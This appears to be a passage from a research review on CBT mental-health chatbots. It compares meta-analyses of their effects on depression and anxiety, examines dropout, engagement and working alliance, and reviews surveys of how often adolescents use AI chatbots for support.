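Positive numbers in the table mean the chatbot did better. The reviews share many trials, so their agreement on depression is less impressive than it looks. Ten of the 14 articles in Yi Feng's review are also in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, by Xinyu Feng and colleagues. Both of those reviews and Yuan's include the 2017 Woebot trial and the trials of XiaoE and XiaoNan, two chatbots for Chinese students.

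These averages include very few adolescents. The only trial with under-18s in either Feng review's depression analysis appears to be the Woebot pilot, which had 17 teenagers. It is also the only trial in Yi Feng's review with a clinical sample (people with a diagnosis). The reviewers compared final scores, so the pilot's effect of 0.91 is largely due to its waiting-list group being more depressed from the start. The confidence interval is so wide (−0.11 to 1.94) that the pilot had little influence on the average. The figure of 0.61 is essentially a result for university students, most of whom had some symptoms but no diagnosis.

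Two reviews suggest that younger people benefit more, but this may not be true of adolescents. In *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Yi Feng's review, found an average effect on depression of 0.36. The effect shrank by about 0.02 for each extra year of participants' average age. But no trial in the review had an average age below 18.8, and the trials of XiaoE and XiaoNan, which had unusually good results, were among the four with the youngest participants on average.

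Yuan and colleagues report an effect of 0.58 for young adults and 0.17 for middle-aged adults. This difference may come from a sorting error. Their table gives the ages in the Malawi trial as 18 to 29, which is their own definition of young, but the width of the intervals shows that they counted the trial as middle-aged. If it is moved to the young group, both averages are about 0.26.

### What an effect of 0.61 means

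Multiplying an effect size by the standard deviation converts it to questionnaire points. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.61 is about 3 points out of 27. A group of students who would otherwise have averaged 11 would average about 8 with the chatbot. The confidence interval runs from just under 2 points to just over 4.

The same effect can be expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen chatbot user has a better score than a randomly chosen member of the control group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, this probability is Φ(0.61 / √2), or 67%, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. It would be 50% if the chatbot had no effect, so the difference is noticeable, but the groups still overlap a great deal. With Yuan's average of 0.40, the probability is 61%, though neither percentage is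 the share of users who benefit.

### Why the reviews disagree about anxiety

The two Feng reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Before removing any outliers, Yi Feng and colleagues found an average effect on anxiety of 0.42, higher than the 0.37 in Xinyu Feng's review. But the ten trials they pooled varied so much that the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.87. Much of the average came from one trial of Elomia, a generative chatbot. Without that trial the effect fell to 0.17, and an adjustment for publication bias reduced it to 0.06. The effects on stress (0.002) and well-being (0.04) were not significant either.

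Xinyu Feng and colleagues kept the Elomia trial in their main analysis. The average effect across their 18 anxiety trials remained significant when they left it out. In their analysis of negative mood, however, removing it cut I² from 83% to zero. That one trial caused nearly all the disagreement between the 11 results, so it is reasonable to suspect that something about it is unusual.

The gap between 0.26 and 0.03 in the two reviews of CBT chatbots for adults has a lot to do with who took part. Gong's team accepted only trials whose participants had at least mild symptoms. They criticise an earlier review for including the Malawi trial and a trial with women who had recently given birth, because neither required participants to have symptoms. Yuan's team included both trials, which together make up more than half the weight in its anxiety result. People who are not anxious have little room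 to become less anxious, so an average near zero is to be expected even if the chatbots help anxious people.

Differences in control groups do not explain Yuan's result, because about 70% of the weight in its anxiety analysis comes from trials with waiting lists, the easiest comparison to beat. Age is not an obvious explanation either. Gong and colleagues found no relation between participants' average age and the effect on anxiety, although their analysis covered only adults.

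Scripted chatbots may reduce anxiety more than AI-based ones. In Gong's review, scripted chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.33 and AI-based ones by 0.16, though the AI-based result could have been due to chance. The three reviews limited to AI-based chatbots (Yi Feng's, Yuan's and Hang's) also found no clear effect on anxiety. Xinyu Feng's review, in which 18 of the 31 trials used scripted chatbots, found a clear effect.

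The difference between the two types in Gong's review is weak evidence that scripts treat anxiety better, because it was not significant and the scripted chatbots had different users. Fourteen of the 29 trials involved people who also had another problem, such as irritable bowel syndrome, frequent headaches or attention deficit, and 11 of those 14 used scripted chatbots. The effect on anxiety was 0.41 in the trials with such participants and 0.15 in the others, a significant difference. A program that helps someone manage bowel symptoms may well make her less anxious about them. For an anxious teenager without such a condition, 0.15 is probably the more relevant figure, and its interval includes zero (−0.02 to 0.32).

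The programs' content is another likely reason for weak results. Hang and colleagues found that only one of their 15 trials explicitly reported exposure, and Yuan and colleagues also found one among their ten. Both teams suggest that this may be why chatbots help less with anxiety than with depression. This explanation fits what is known about CBT, but there are too few trials to test whether adding exposure would help.

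Together, the reviews suggest that chatbots have a small average effect on anxiety in people who have symptoms, perhaps between 0.1 and 0.3. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found an effect of 0.19. The Kai trial found a larger effect, roughly 0.44 against a waiting list. Because Kai is newer than most of the pooled chatbots, this result may be a better guide to what current products can do with students.

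### What the generative trials allow

Only three of the 31 trials in Xinyu Feng's review, including the Elomia trial, tested generative chatbots. Generative chatbots had the largest average effect of any chatbot type on a combined measure of distress, but their results on depression alone varied so widely that the average effect was not statistically significant.

The reviews disagree on which chatbots are generative. Yuan and colleagues count two, XiaoE and Emohaa, and report nearly the same effect on depression for them (0.27) as for retrieval-based chatbots (0.25). Xinyu Feng's team classes XiaoE as retrieval-based, and Hang's team says it is both. Because the generative group contains only two trials, reclassifying one changes the result.

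Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled a larger set of 14 randomised trials, covering very different uses of chatbots, and found an average effect of 0.30 on problems such as depression and anxiety. The interval around that average (0.004 to 0.59) barely excludes zero, and the prediction interval for a new trial runs from 0.85 against the chatbots to 1.67 in their favour. One of the trials used ChatGPT to answer patients' questions before knee surgery, and another measured anxiety among people taking an English course, so the average is weak evidence about CBT. Zhang and colleagues also found few studies of younger users and recommend more research with adolescents.

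Differences between trials also weaken comparisons between types of chatbot. The trials randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a control group, not to different types of chatbot, so the groups of trials also differ in participants, length and control condition. A fair test would randomly assign people to a generative or a scripted version of the same program. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies compare the two types directly.

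The pooled evidence is mostly about older technology. Gong's team searched until February 2026 and found no eligible trial of a CBT chatbot built on a modern large language model. The individual trials of Therabot and Kai are more informative about generative products than any of these averages.

### Weak comparisons

Xinyu Feng's team found no significant difference between chatbots and active controls on its combined measure of distress. Two other reviews seem to contradict this. In Yi Feng's review, the effect size for depression was 0.62 against active controls. In Gong's, it was 0.60, slightly larger than against passive controls.

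The contradiction arises partly from how the reviews label comparison groups. Xinyu Feng and colleagues classify e-books separately, as information controls. Gong and colleagues use only two categories, active and passive. Their passive category covers only waiting lists and groups that get nothing or just fill in questionnaires, so an e-book has to count as active. Hang and colleagues list the comparison groups in the XiaoE and XiaoNan trials as active, but Yuan's table shows that both groups received e-books. Some of the chatbots' apparent success against active treatment therefore comes from comparisons with reading material.

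In Yuan's review, the effect on depression varied with what the chatbot was compared with. Five of the ten trials compared a chatbot with a book, and their average effect was 0.53. When the reviewers left those trials out, the overall effect was smaller and no longer significant. In the two trials that compared a chatbot with conventional care, the effect was 0.09, which could easily have been due to chance.

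A chatbot that only matches an effective treatment is still useful. But the "active" comparison groups in the reviews differ so much that the average results cannot show whether chatbots match therapy, a website or a leaflet.

### Bias and unpublished trials

Xinyu Feng and colleagues rated 25 of their 31 trials at high risk of bias. They were concerned about 16 trials because participants scored their own symptoms and knew which treatment they were getting, and about 14 because too many results were missing. In Yi Feng's review, one trial met all six quality criteria and six met fewer than three. One of Yi Feng's co-authors is affiliated with Lingxin AI, a chatbot company in Beijing, though the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

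Poor methods probably don't account for the whole benefit, although they usually exaggerate benefits. In Gong's review, the four trials with a low risk of bias had an average effect on depression of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the 13 with a high risk. The difference could be chance, but Hang's team also found larger effects in better trials. Even in the better trials, it is hard to hide from participants that they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may still inflate the measured benefit. Both Gong's and Yuan's teams rated the certainty of the evidence on depression immediately after treatment as low, which means the true effect may differ substantially from the average.

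Publication bias, which arises when disappointing results stay unpublished, is harder to assess. Reviewers look for it by plotting each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some are missing. Egger's test checks whether the plot is lopsided. The trim-and-fill method adds hypothetical trials to balance the plot, then recalculates the average. In Yi Feng's review, it added two trials, which reduced the effect on anxiety from 0.17 to 0.06.

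Checks for publication bias in the depression results gave mixed results. Egger's test found an asymmetric funnel plot in Yuan's and Xinyu Feng's reviews but not in the other two, and trim-and-fill added no trials in any of the three reviews that used it. These methods work poorly with ten or so trials, and asymmetry can have causes other than publication bias.

The reviews are missing at least one relevant trial. Woebot Health's trial with 246 participants aged 16 and 17 has never appeared in a journal, so none of the reviews could use its results. Yi Feng's team chose not to look for unpublished trials because it considered their quality relatively low. The Woebot trial had about 14 times as many under-18s as the pilot that represents this age group in the team's depression analysis.

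### Missing follow-up

Three of the four meta-analyses did not pool results from after treatment ended, because too few trials measured them and those that did chose different dates. The fourth, by Gong and colleagues, pooled the last follow-up in each trial. The effect on depression was 0.32 in nine trials, compared with 0.55 at the end of treatment. With a standard deviation of 5 points on the PHQ-9, the effect shrank from nearly 3 points to about 1.6. The effect on anxiety was 0.19 in eight trials and no longer statistically significant.

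These figures may not show how much of the benefit fades, since only a minority of trials had a follow-up, and those trials may have had weaker effects from the start. The follow-ups were also short. Of the 11 trials in Gong's review that reported one, five stopped at one month, two at eight weeks, and only one continued to six months. Depression often returns after recovery, and a school year is longer than any of these follow-ups, so the pooled trials cannot show whether a student's improvement lasts through the year.

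## Engagement, dropout and attachment to the chatbot

Many people who start using a CBT chatbot stop within weeks. Studies describe this as poor engagement, low adherence or attrition, but these terms can refer to different events. A user may stop opening the app, or may stop answering the study's questionnaires, whether or not they still use the app. Users may also stop because they feel better, which is the aim of CBT.

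People can stay in a study while hardly using the app. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave adults the Limbic Care app for six weeks. In the last week, 83% filled in the questionnaire, but the average user opened the app once and spent five minutes on it. The researchers paid participants for answering questionnaires, not for using the app.

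Gleason and colleagues report that in the hospital trial of Woebot for Adolescents, 93% of the chatbot group used it in at least two of the four weeks, but 28% of all patients in the trial had no complete depression score at the end.

Of the reasons young people stop using a chatbot, recovery is the hardest to detect. A girl who deletes the app because she feels better after making up with her friends leaves the same usage record as one who deletes it in frustration. Researchers could tell them apart only with a later questionnaire, and people who have stopped using the app are the least likely to answer one.

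### How many people leave

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, 17 of the 31 trials lost more than 20% of the people assigned to the chatbot. Gong and colleagues reviewed 29 trials of CBT chatbots with adults and found an average attrition of 22%. They call this promising, partly because 27 of the trials lost less than half of their participants, the cut-off they cite for an effective digital program. This standard is lenient, because a trial that loses 45% of its participants provides little evidence about how well the program works.

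The share of users who completed the program varied much more, from 2.8% to 94%, partly because studies use different definitions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* points out that some studies count logins as engagement while others count finished modules. It concludes that people drop out of AI-based programs about as often as they drop out of traditional ones.

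High usage figures can therefore be misleading. Tulbure and colleagues gave a chatbot to 17 Romanian students who were also attending group therapy, and describe engagement as high because the median student was active on 23 of 34 days. But the median student had only three conversations and sent 15 messages in total, so students must often have written nothing on days counted as "active".

Attrition rates also exclude people who never started. In the same study, two of the 19 students who began the program dropped out, a rate of 10.5%. Another 18 students qualified but never came to a session, so fewer than half of those eligible finished.

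A health service would probably also see low uptake and high dropout. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa with London patients waiting for NHS talking therapy. The researchers invited 625 patients, of whom 99 consented and 76 entered the trial. That uptake seems low for a free app offered to people who had already asked for help. The researchers then lost contact with 30 of the 76. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it, but so few patients remained that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

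### What users complain about

The most common complaint, reported in ten of the 31 trials in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, was that conversations were repetitive or rigid. Users in seven trials reported technical faults such as glitches, loops and slow replies. In six, users were frustrated that the chatbot could not handle open-ended or unexpected answers, and in five they found the conversations too general or shallow.

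A modern language model should handle unexpected answers better, but the other problems remain. The chatbot in Tulbure's study ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and received a summary of each student's earlier conversations. Students still complained that it kept telling them to breathe and asked again about things they had already explained. One stopped using it because it felt "very impersonal". Others were annoyed at having to enter a password each time, a problem that is unrelated to the quality of the therapy and would be easy to fix.

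These complaints are only a rough guide to why people leave, because most come from participants who stayed long enough to give feedback. Someone too depressed to open the app is unlikely to say so in a survey. However, Gong and colleagues link very high dropout in one trial to inaccurate or irrelevant replies.

### How dropout distorts a result

Suppose researchers give a chatbot to 100 people. Seventy finish the trial and improve by 4 points on the PHQ-9. The other 30 drop out and, unknown to the researchers, improve by only 1 point. The control group, in which nobody drops out, improves by 2.5 points.

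If the researchers analyse only the people who finished, the chatbot's benefit seems to be 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 points. But the average improvement of all 100 people is (70 × 4 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 3.1 points, so the real benefit is 0.6 points, and leaving out the dropouts makes the chatbot look two and a half times as effective as it is.

The size of the error depends on what happened to the people who left, which the researchers usually don't know:

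| Change among the 30 who left | Average improvement of all 100 | Real benefit over controls | Benefit if only finishers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got worse by 1 point | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Improved by 1 point | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Improved by 2.5 points, like the controls | 3.55 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Improved by 5 points and felt no need to continue | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The last row shows that dropout can also hide a benefit if people leave because they have recovered. In the 2017 Woebot trial, the control group, which was given an e-book, lost more than three times the share of participants that the chatbot group did. If the e-book readers who stopped answering had recovered, the trial overstated Woebot's advantage, but if they were the most depressed, it understated it.

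The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to. Of the 29 trials in Gong's review, 16 analysed only the people who finished. The other 13 used intention-to-treat, but that requires estimating the missing scores, generally by assuming that people who left would have done as well as similar people who stayed. In the example, if the 30 people who left looked just like the others when they joined, they would get an estimated improvement of about 4 points, and the false benefit of 1.5 points would remain. Contacting the people who left and asking them to fill in a final questionnaire is slower, but it is the only way to find out how they are.

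### Does generated conversation keep people engaged?

McFadyen and colleagues tested this directly with 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned 322 to the Limbic Care app and 218 to a digital workbook, and later excluded nine of the workbook group who had used both. The average age was about 37. Both groups had the same CBT lessons and exercises, in the same order, for worry, low mood or poor sleep. The workbook presented them as text with boxes to fill in, while the app worked through them in a generated conversation and also offered open-ended chat.

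| Average per person | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened in six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use in six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in week 1 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Minutes of use in week 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 (depression) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

People used the app nearly four times as long as the workbook. Use of both fell steeply, and even the app group did far fewer than the four sessions a week the researchers recommended.

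The chatbot group's extra time may not mean that they did more CBT. The researchers had planned to compare how much of the therapy people completed, but could not tell which workbook pages people had viewed, so they compared minutes instead. A conversation takes longer than reading the same exercise on a page, and people spent some of the time on open-ended chat. Ten per cent of the workbook group had also printed the workbook, and the tracking did not record what they did on paper.

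The app did not reduce symptoms more than the workbook. In a further analysis, the results were about six times more likely if the two groups had improved equally than if they had improved by different amounts. Participants found the app easier to use and more personal than the workbook, but no more useful.

Limbic's researchers ran the trial and had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more, so they had no obvious motive to produce this result. The trial is the best available test of whether generated conversation adds anything to written CBT exercises. It found no added benefit for anxiety or depression among adults using the material unprompted.

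The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either version worked. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both probably did, because scores fell by more than they typically do on a waiting list. But the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9, almost exactly as much as both groups did here.

Other chatbots have held people's attention for longer. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot's users spent an average of six hours with it over the trial, or about 45 minutes a week. ReachMD reports that students with Kai used it for 83 minutes over three days each week, and that 61% were still active through week 12. Limbic Care's users averaged about ten minutes a week. Reminders may explain much of the gap, since Kai and Therabot both prompted their users daily for at least part of the trial,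 while Limbic Care deliberately sent no reminders.

### Why more use does not prove more benefit

McFadyen and colleagues also divided each group into heavier and lighter users. The heavier users' anxiety and depression scores fell faster, by about an extra 0.15 points a week, or nearly 1 point over the six weeks. The researchers take this as a sign that the material was helping, but they acknowledge that the relationship is only a correlation, and there are several other ways to explain it.

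Feeling better can lead people to use a chatbot more. Depression drains energy and concentration, so a person whose mood lifts for some other reason may find it easier to open the app and do an exercise. Something else can also cause both the improvement and the use. A student who has just finished exams has more time for the app and less to worry about. A motivated person may do the exercises and also start running and call a friend, which could also lift their mood.

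There is reason to doubt that heavy users improved faster because they spent more time with the material. Assigning people to the app rather than the workbook almost quadrupled that time. If more time reduced symptoms, the app group should have improved more, but it didn't. The researchers also defined heavy and light use separately for each group, so heavy workbook users had probably spent much less time than heavy app users. Yet heavy use was associated with faster improvement to a similar degree in both groups. This suggests that heavy users differed from light users in some way that mattered more than time spent.

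The app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot picks an exercise to suit the user's problem, seemed more promising. People who did more of them had larger falls in anxiety. But anxiety and depression fell at similar rates in the 94 people who had done any guided sessions and in workbook users who had read at least a few pages. The guided-session group did better only on a measure of how well people coped with work, home and relationships. People had chosen whether to do the sessions, and the researchers had made many comparisons, so the possible benefit still needs testing in another trial.

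Four trials in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* tested whether people who used the chatbot more also improved more. They did in two trials, for symptoms of attention deficit and for loneliness. For anxiety and depression, the link could have been due to chance. In the Kai trial, students who wrote more also tended to improve more. None of these results shows that using the chatbot more caused the improvement. A better test would randomly assign some users to receive reminders, then compare their symptoms with those of the other users.

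### Working alliance with a program

Patients who report a stronger working alliance with a human therapist tend to do better. Researchers have therefore asked chatbot users about their alliance with the chatbot. The hospital trial of Woebot for Adolescents used a standard 12-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, and replaced the word "therapist" with "Woebot".

| Working alliance at week four | Chatbot | Group CBT |
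|---|---|---|
| Agreement on goals | 3.81 | 3.55 |
| Agreement on tasks | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Bond | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| Total | 3.73 | 3.63 |

The bond scores are medians and the rest are averages. The total scores were even closer (3.70 and 3.65) among the 101 patients with complete depression questionnaires. Both groups rated the bond highly, but a clinician who sees up to ten teenagers at once by video, for four hours in total, has little chance to get to know any of them. A therapist who saw each patient individually might have scored higher.

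Other studies report similar scores. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports average alliance scores of 3.36 overall and 3.80 for bond among chatbot users, close to the scores for CBT with a human. According to Dartmouth, Therabot's users also rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with in-person providers.

Dolan reports that students in the Kai trial rated the chatbot as highly for warmth and professionalism as the psychologists who led the therapy groups. The trial used 15 questions adapted from a questionnaire for rating counsellors, which is different from the one used for Woebot, so the two chatbots' scores are not comparable. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31) and had lower symptoms (−0.58). With the other variables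 in the model held constant, a student whose alliance score was one standard deviation above average tended to have symptoms more than half a standard deviation lower.

That is a strong association, but students rated both the chatbot and their own symptoms. Students who feel better are likely to think more warmly of the chatbot they have been using, so the alliance may partly result from the improvement. In an interview with HCPLive, Shoshani calls the alliance with an AI "functionally similar" to one with a person. The Kai results are consistent with that description but do not prove it.

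The questionnaire probably doesn't measure the same thing in both cases. Its questions about the bond are about whether the therapist likes, respects and appreciates the patient. A teenager can be right or wrong about a therapist's opinion of her, but a scripted program has no opinion, so she may instead be rating its friendly tone or going along with the fiction that Woebot is a character. The questions about goals also change meaning, because a therapist and a patient negotiate what to work on, while a user can only accept or reject a fixed program's goals.

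Some results suggest that high alliance scores are easy to get. Adults given the rules-based version of Woebot felt as strong a bond as those given the far more accurate generative version, although a person would probably notice if a human therapist often misunderstood her. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) found that 527 users of Clare, a generative chatbot that people talk or type to, reported an alliance early on. If people feel an alliance before they have done much work with the chatbot, the score probably reflects a good first impression more than a working relationship.

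Even so, the scores are useful for comparing chatbots and for finding out whether users are comfortable. They also suggest that most users don't find a chatbot cold, which was a reasonable fear. But similar scores do not show that a chatbot uses the relationship as a good therapist does, for example by noticing that a patient has gone quiet and asking why.

### What human support adds

Human support might keep people from dropping out, since it is harder to ignore a person who expects to hear from you. The largest recent trial of digital CBT with human support tested an app with coaching, not a chatbot. Newman, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2026), in *Population-based RCT of a digital cognitive-behavioural guided self-help intervention*, offered mental health screening to students at 26 American colleges, and 39,194 took it. They randomly assigned 6,205 students who had, or were at high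 risk of, anxiety, depression or an eating disorder to the app or to a referral to their college's services.

By six months, 74.4% of the students offered the app had taken up a service, compared with 30.2% of those given a referral. The app group was also less likely to have a mental disorder, with an odds ratio of 0.80 at six weeks, 0.77 at six months and 0.82 at two years. If half of the referred students had a disorder at six months, an odds ratio of 0.77 would mean that about 43% of the app group did. This benefit is modest for each student but would be worthwhile across a whole campus. It was still present at two years, which is four times as long as the longest follow-up in Gong's review of CBT chatbots.

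The trial can't show how much of this was due to the coaches. The app group got a different treatment, easier access to it and a person to support them, and any of these could explain the result. Isolating the coaches' effect would require a third group with the app but no coach. The trial does suggest that screening students and immediately offering them help reaches many more of them than a referral does. In WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health* (2026), Denise Wilfley, one of the researchers, argues that universities should be more proactive about mental health.

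Tulbure and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement, in which people delivered the therapy and a chatbot supported it. Students had four weekly group sessions on managing emotions and could use the chatbot in between. Anxiety fell by 3 points on the GAD-7, while depression did not change significantly. The study had no control group. The students also received €10 for each session they attended, which may have increased attendance.

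The students' comments are more informative than their scores. Several used the chatbot late at night, when no therapist was available, and some found it easier to be open with it than with a group of strangers. One said it had helped her calm down during something like a panic attack. But the students preferred the group meetings, because talking to others with the same problems was itself a relief.

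Hardly any students shared their chatbot conversations with their therapist, though doing so would have let the therapist see how they were applying the skills. The median student shared none, and one student accounted for 26 of the 31 or so conversations shared. If other programs want therapists to learn from these conversations, they may need to make sharing part of the sessions instead of leaving it to the student. However, some students were open with the chatbot because nobody was judging them, and making sharing routine would risk that openness.

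### Dependence and loneliness

A chatbot that people like using can also become hard to give up. Some of Tulbure's students raised this concern without being asked to rate it, and one feared that people would stop talking to those around them. Two Woebot users missed the chatbot after they stopped using it, which Gleason and colleagues take as a sign of how powerful the approach is. They suggest that some patients may need it for longer. It could equally be a sign of dependence, and two cases are too few to tell which.

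The best-known evidence on loneliness comes from a four-week randomised trial of a general-purpose chatbot, published in 2025 by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start. But those who spent the most time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it than the rest.

The trial does not show that long conversations made anyone lonely. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to keep talking. The link between use and improvement in the Limbic trial has the same problem, so both correlations need equal caution. If anything, the evidence on purpose-built chatbots links use to less loneliness. Loneliness fell in the week-long Psy-Bot trial, and in one of the trials that *The Effectiveness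 of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers, more frequent use went with a larger fall in loneliness.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who use chatbots for their mental health. Those who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more often, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.26). About 11% of respondents had had a negative experience, such as feeling misunderstood, being flattered or suffering some harmful effect in their lives.

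Another worry is that a chatbot will replace help from people. Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, while Limbic's users became more likely to, as did the workbook group, by about the same amount. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict, and neither followed people long enough to see who went to a therapist.

None of this research establishes how many hours are too many for a 14-year-old, and a time limit would probably be the wrong test for parents or schools to use. A boy who talks to a chatbot every evening for two weeks while he works up to eating in the school canteen is using it heavily but well. A girl who asks it eight times in one night whether her friends hate her may spend less time on it, but her use is more worrying. CBT therapists regard repeated requests for reassurance as a habit that keeps anxiety going, because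 the relief wears off and the person has to ask again.

High use is a warning sign when it takes the place of sleep, schoolwork or friends, when the user hides it or panics without it, or when it keeps rising while her symptoms stay the same. In a successful course of CBT, use should taper off as she learns to do the exercises in her head. A company that judges its chatbot by minutes of use or weekly returning users would count that tapering as a failure.

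## Surveys of young people who use chatbots for support

Surveys show how many young people turn to chatbots on their own, whereas in the trials researchers chose the chatbot and gave it to participants. In the latest American survey, 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had used chatbots for mental health advice. In a much larger survey of English pupils, 2.7% had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and how the questions were worded.

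### Two American surveys

The first American survey, in February and March 2025, reached 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% had ever used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The second survey, in November 2025, reached 1,009 people of the same ages, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 19.2%. Both surveys used panels built from random samples of US households, which makes them more reliable than polls that anyone can answer, but only 50% of those invited took part in the first and 58% in the second.

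Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) puts the increase at 60%. Rounding the two results to "one in eight" and "one in five" gives that figure, but the unrounded results give 47%. Some of the increase may be due to changes in the survey. The second version added "stressed" to the list of feelings and named Character.AI, a companion chatbot, among its examples. Its respondents were also somewhat older.

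The published percentages imply that nearly all the growth was among adolescents. Use by 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, so the rate among 12- to 17-year-olds must have doubled from about 8% to about 16%. Regular use did not grow. People who asked for advice at least once a month made up 8.6% of everyone in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, while their share of users fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The new users seem to be mostly teenagers who have tried chatbots a few times.

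In the second survey, 25.0% of girls and young women had used a chatbot this way, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of boys and young men. Of all users, 25.0% found the advice very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. Most (63.3%) had told nobody that they used a chatbot for this, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, with some telling both. The trusted adult category combines parents, teachers and doctors, so at most one user in six had told a parent. McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figure for how many young people tell their parents about seeing a human therapist, so it is hard to say whether chatbot users are unusually secretive.

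### The English survey

*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that 24,132 pupils completed during the school day between February and May 2025. The pupils were mostly aged 11 to 18, with an average age of 14, and their schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. The survey asked which sources of mental health support they had used in the past year, and 662 pupils (2.7%) ticked "AI/LLM platforms", which listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples.

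Of the 580 who rated the support, 55.9% found it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. The American survey offered no neutral answer, so its figure of 92% can't be compared directly with the 55.9%. Adding the English pupils who chose "neither" to those who chose "helpful" gives 87%, close to the American figure. Among users, 63.2% wanted more support than they had received, from any source.

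Use was highest among pupils facing more difficulties and among ethnic minorities. Asian pupils and those in the "other" ethnic category had more than three times the odds of White pupils. Trans and gender-diverse pupils had 2.24 times the odds of their peers, and pupils who often lacked enough food had 1.87 times the odds. Pupils were also more likely to use AI if they were often lonely (odds ratio 1.58), had ever harmed themselves (1.39) or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The survey doesn't explain the high rate among Asian pupils, but loneliness or depression alone can't account for it, because these comparisons hold the other measured characteristics constant.

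### Why the figures differ

Two further surveys help explain the gap. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports a figure for American teenagers alone, and the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports one for nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales.

| Survey | When | Ages | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | Feb–Mar 2025 | 12–21 | Ever, for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
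| McBain and colleagues, second survey | Nov 2025 | 12–21 | Ever, for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Pew Research Center | Sept–Oct 2025 | 13–17 | Ever, for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Feb–May 2025 | Mostly 11–18 | Past year, as a source of mental health support | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Published 2025 | 13–17 | Past year, AI chatbots for mental health support | 25% |

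Differences in timing and age explain much of the gap between the American and English results. The first American survey took place at almost the same time as the English one, so its 13.1% is a fairer comparison than 19.2%. Excluding respondents over 17 lowers that figure to about 8%, which reduces the gap from sevenfold to about threefold. The American surveys asked about any use ever and the English one about the past year, but this difference matters less because ChatGPT had been public for only a little over two years.

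Wording probably explains much of the rest. A girl who is upset after a row with a friend and asks ChatGPT what to text them has sought advice when sad, so she would say yes to the American question. But she may not think of that conversation as mental health support when she is shown a list that runs from websites to specialist mental health services. Okechukwu and colleagues say that this framing may have lowered their estimate.

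*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 that put chatbot use at 23% for seeking advice and 3% for emotional help or therapy. The choice of label can therefore change the result considerably. Some of the advice may have had nothing to do with mental health, but it is difficult to decide what counts. Across all ages, the estimates Bodner and colleagues found ranged from 3% to 70%. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while the others averaged 35.8%.

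Differences between countries do not explain the results well, since the 25% found in England and Wales is higher than either American figure. The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the school survey's 2.7%, because both surveys asked about mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund's respondents were older on average, and its survey reported AI use as one of several kinds of online support, which may have led more of them to count it. The school survey did not sample schools at random, and a quarter of the pupils who took part never reached the question about AI. Neither result is a reason to think that English teenagers use chatbots less than American ones.

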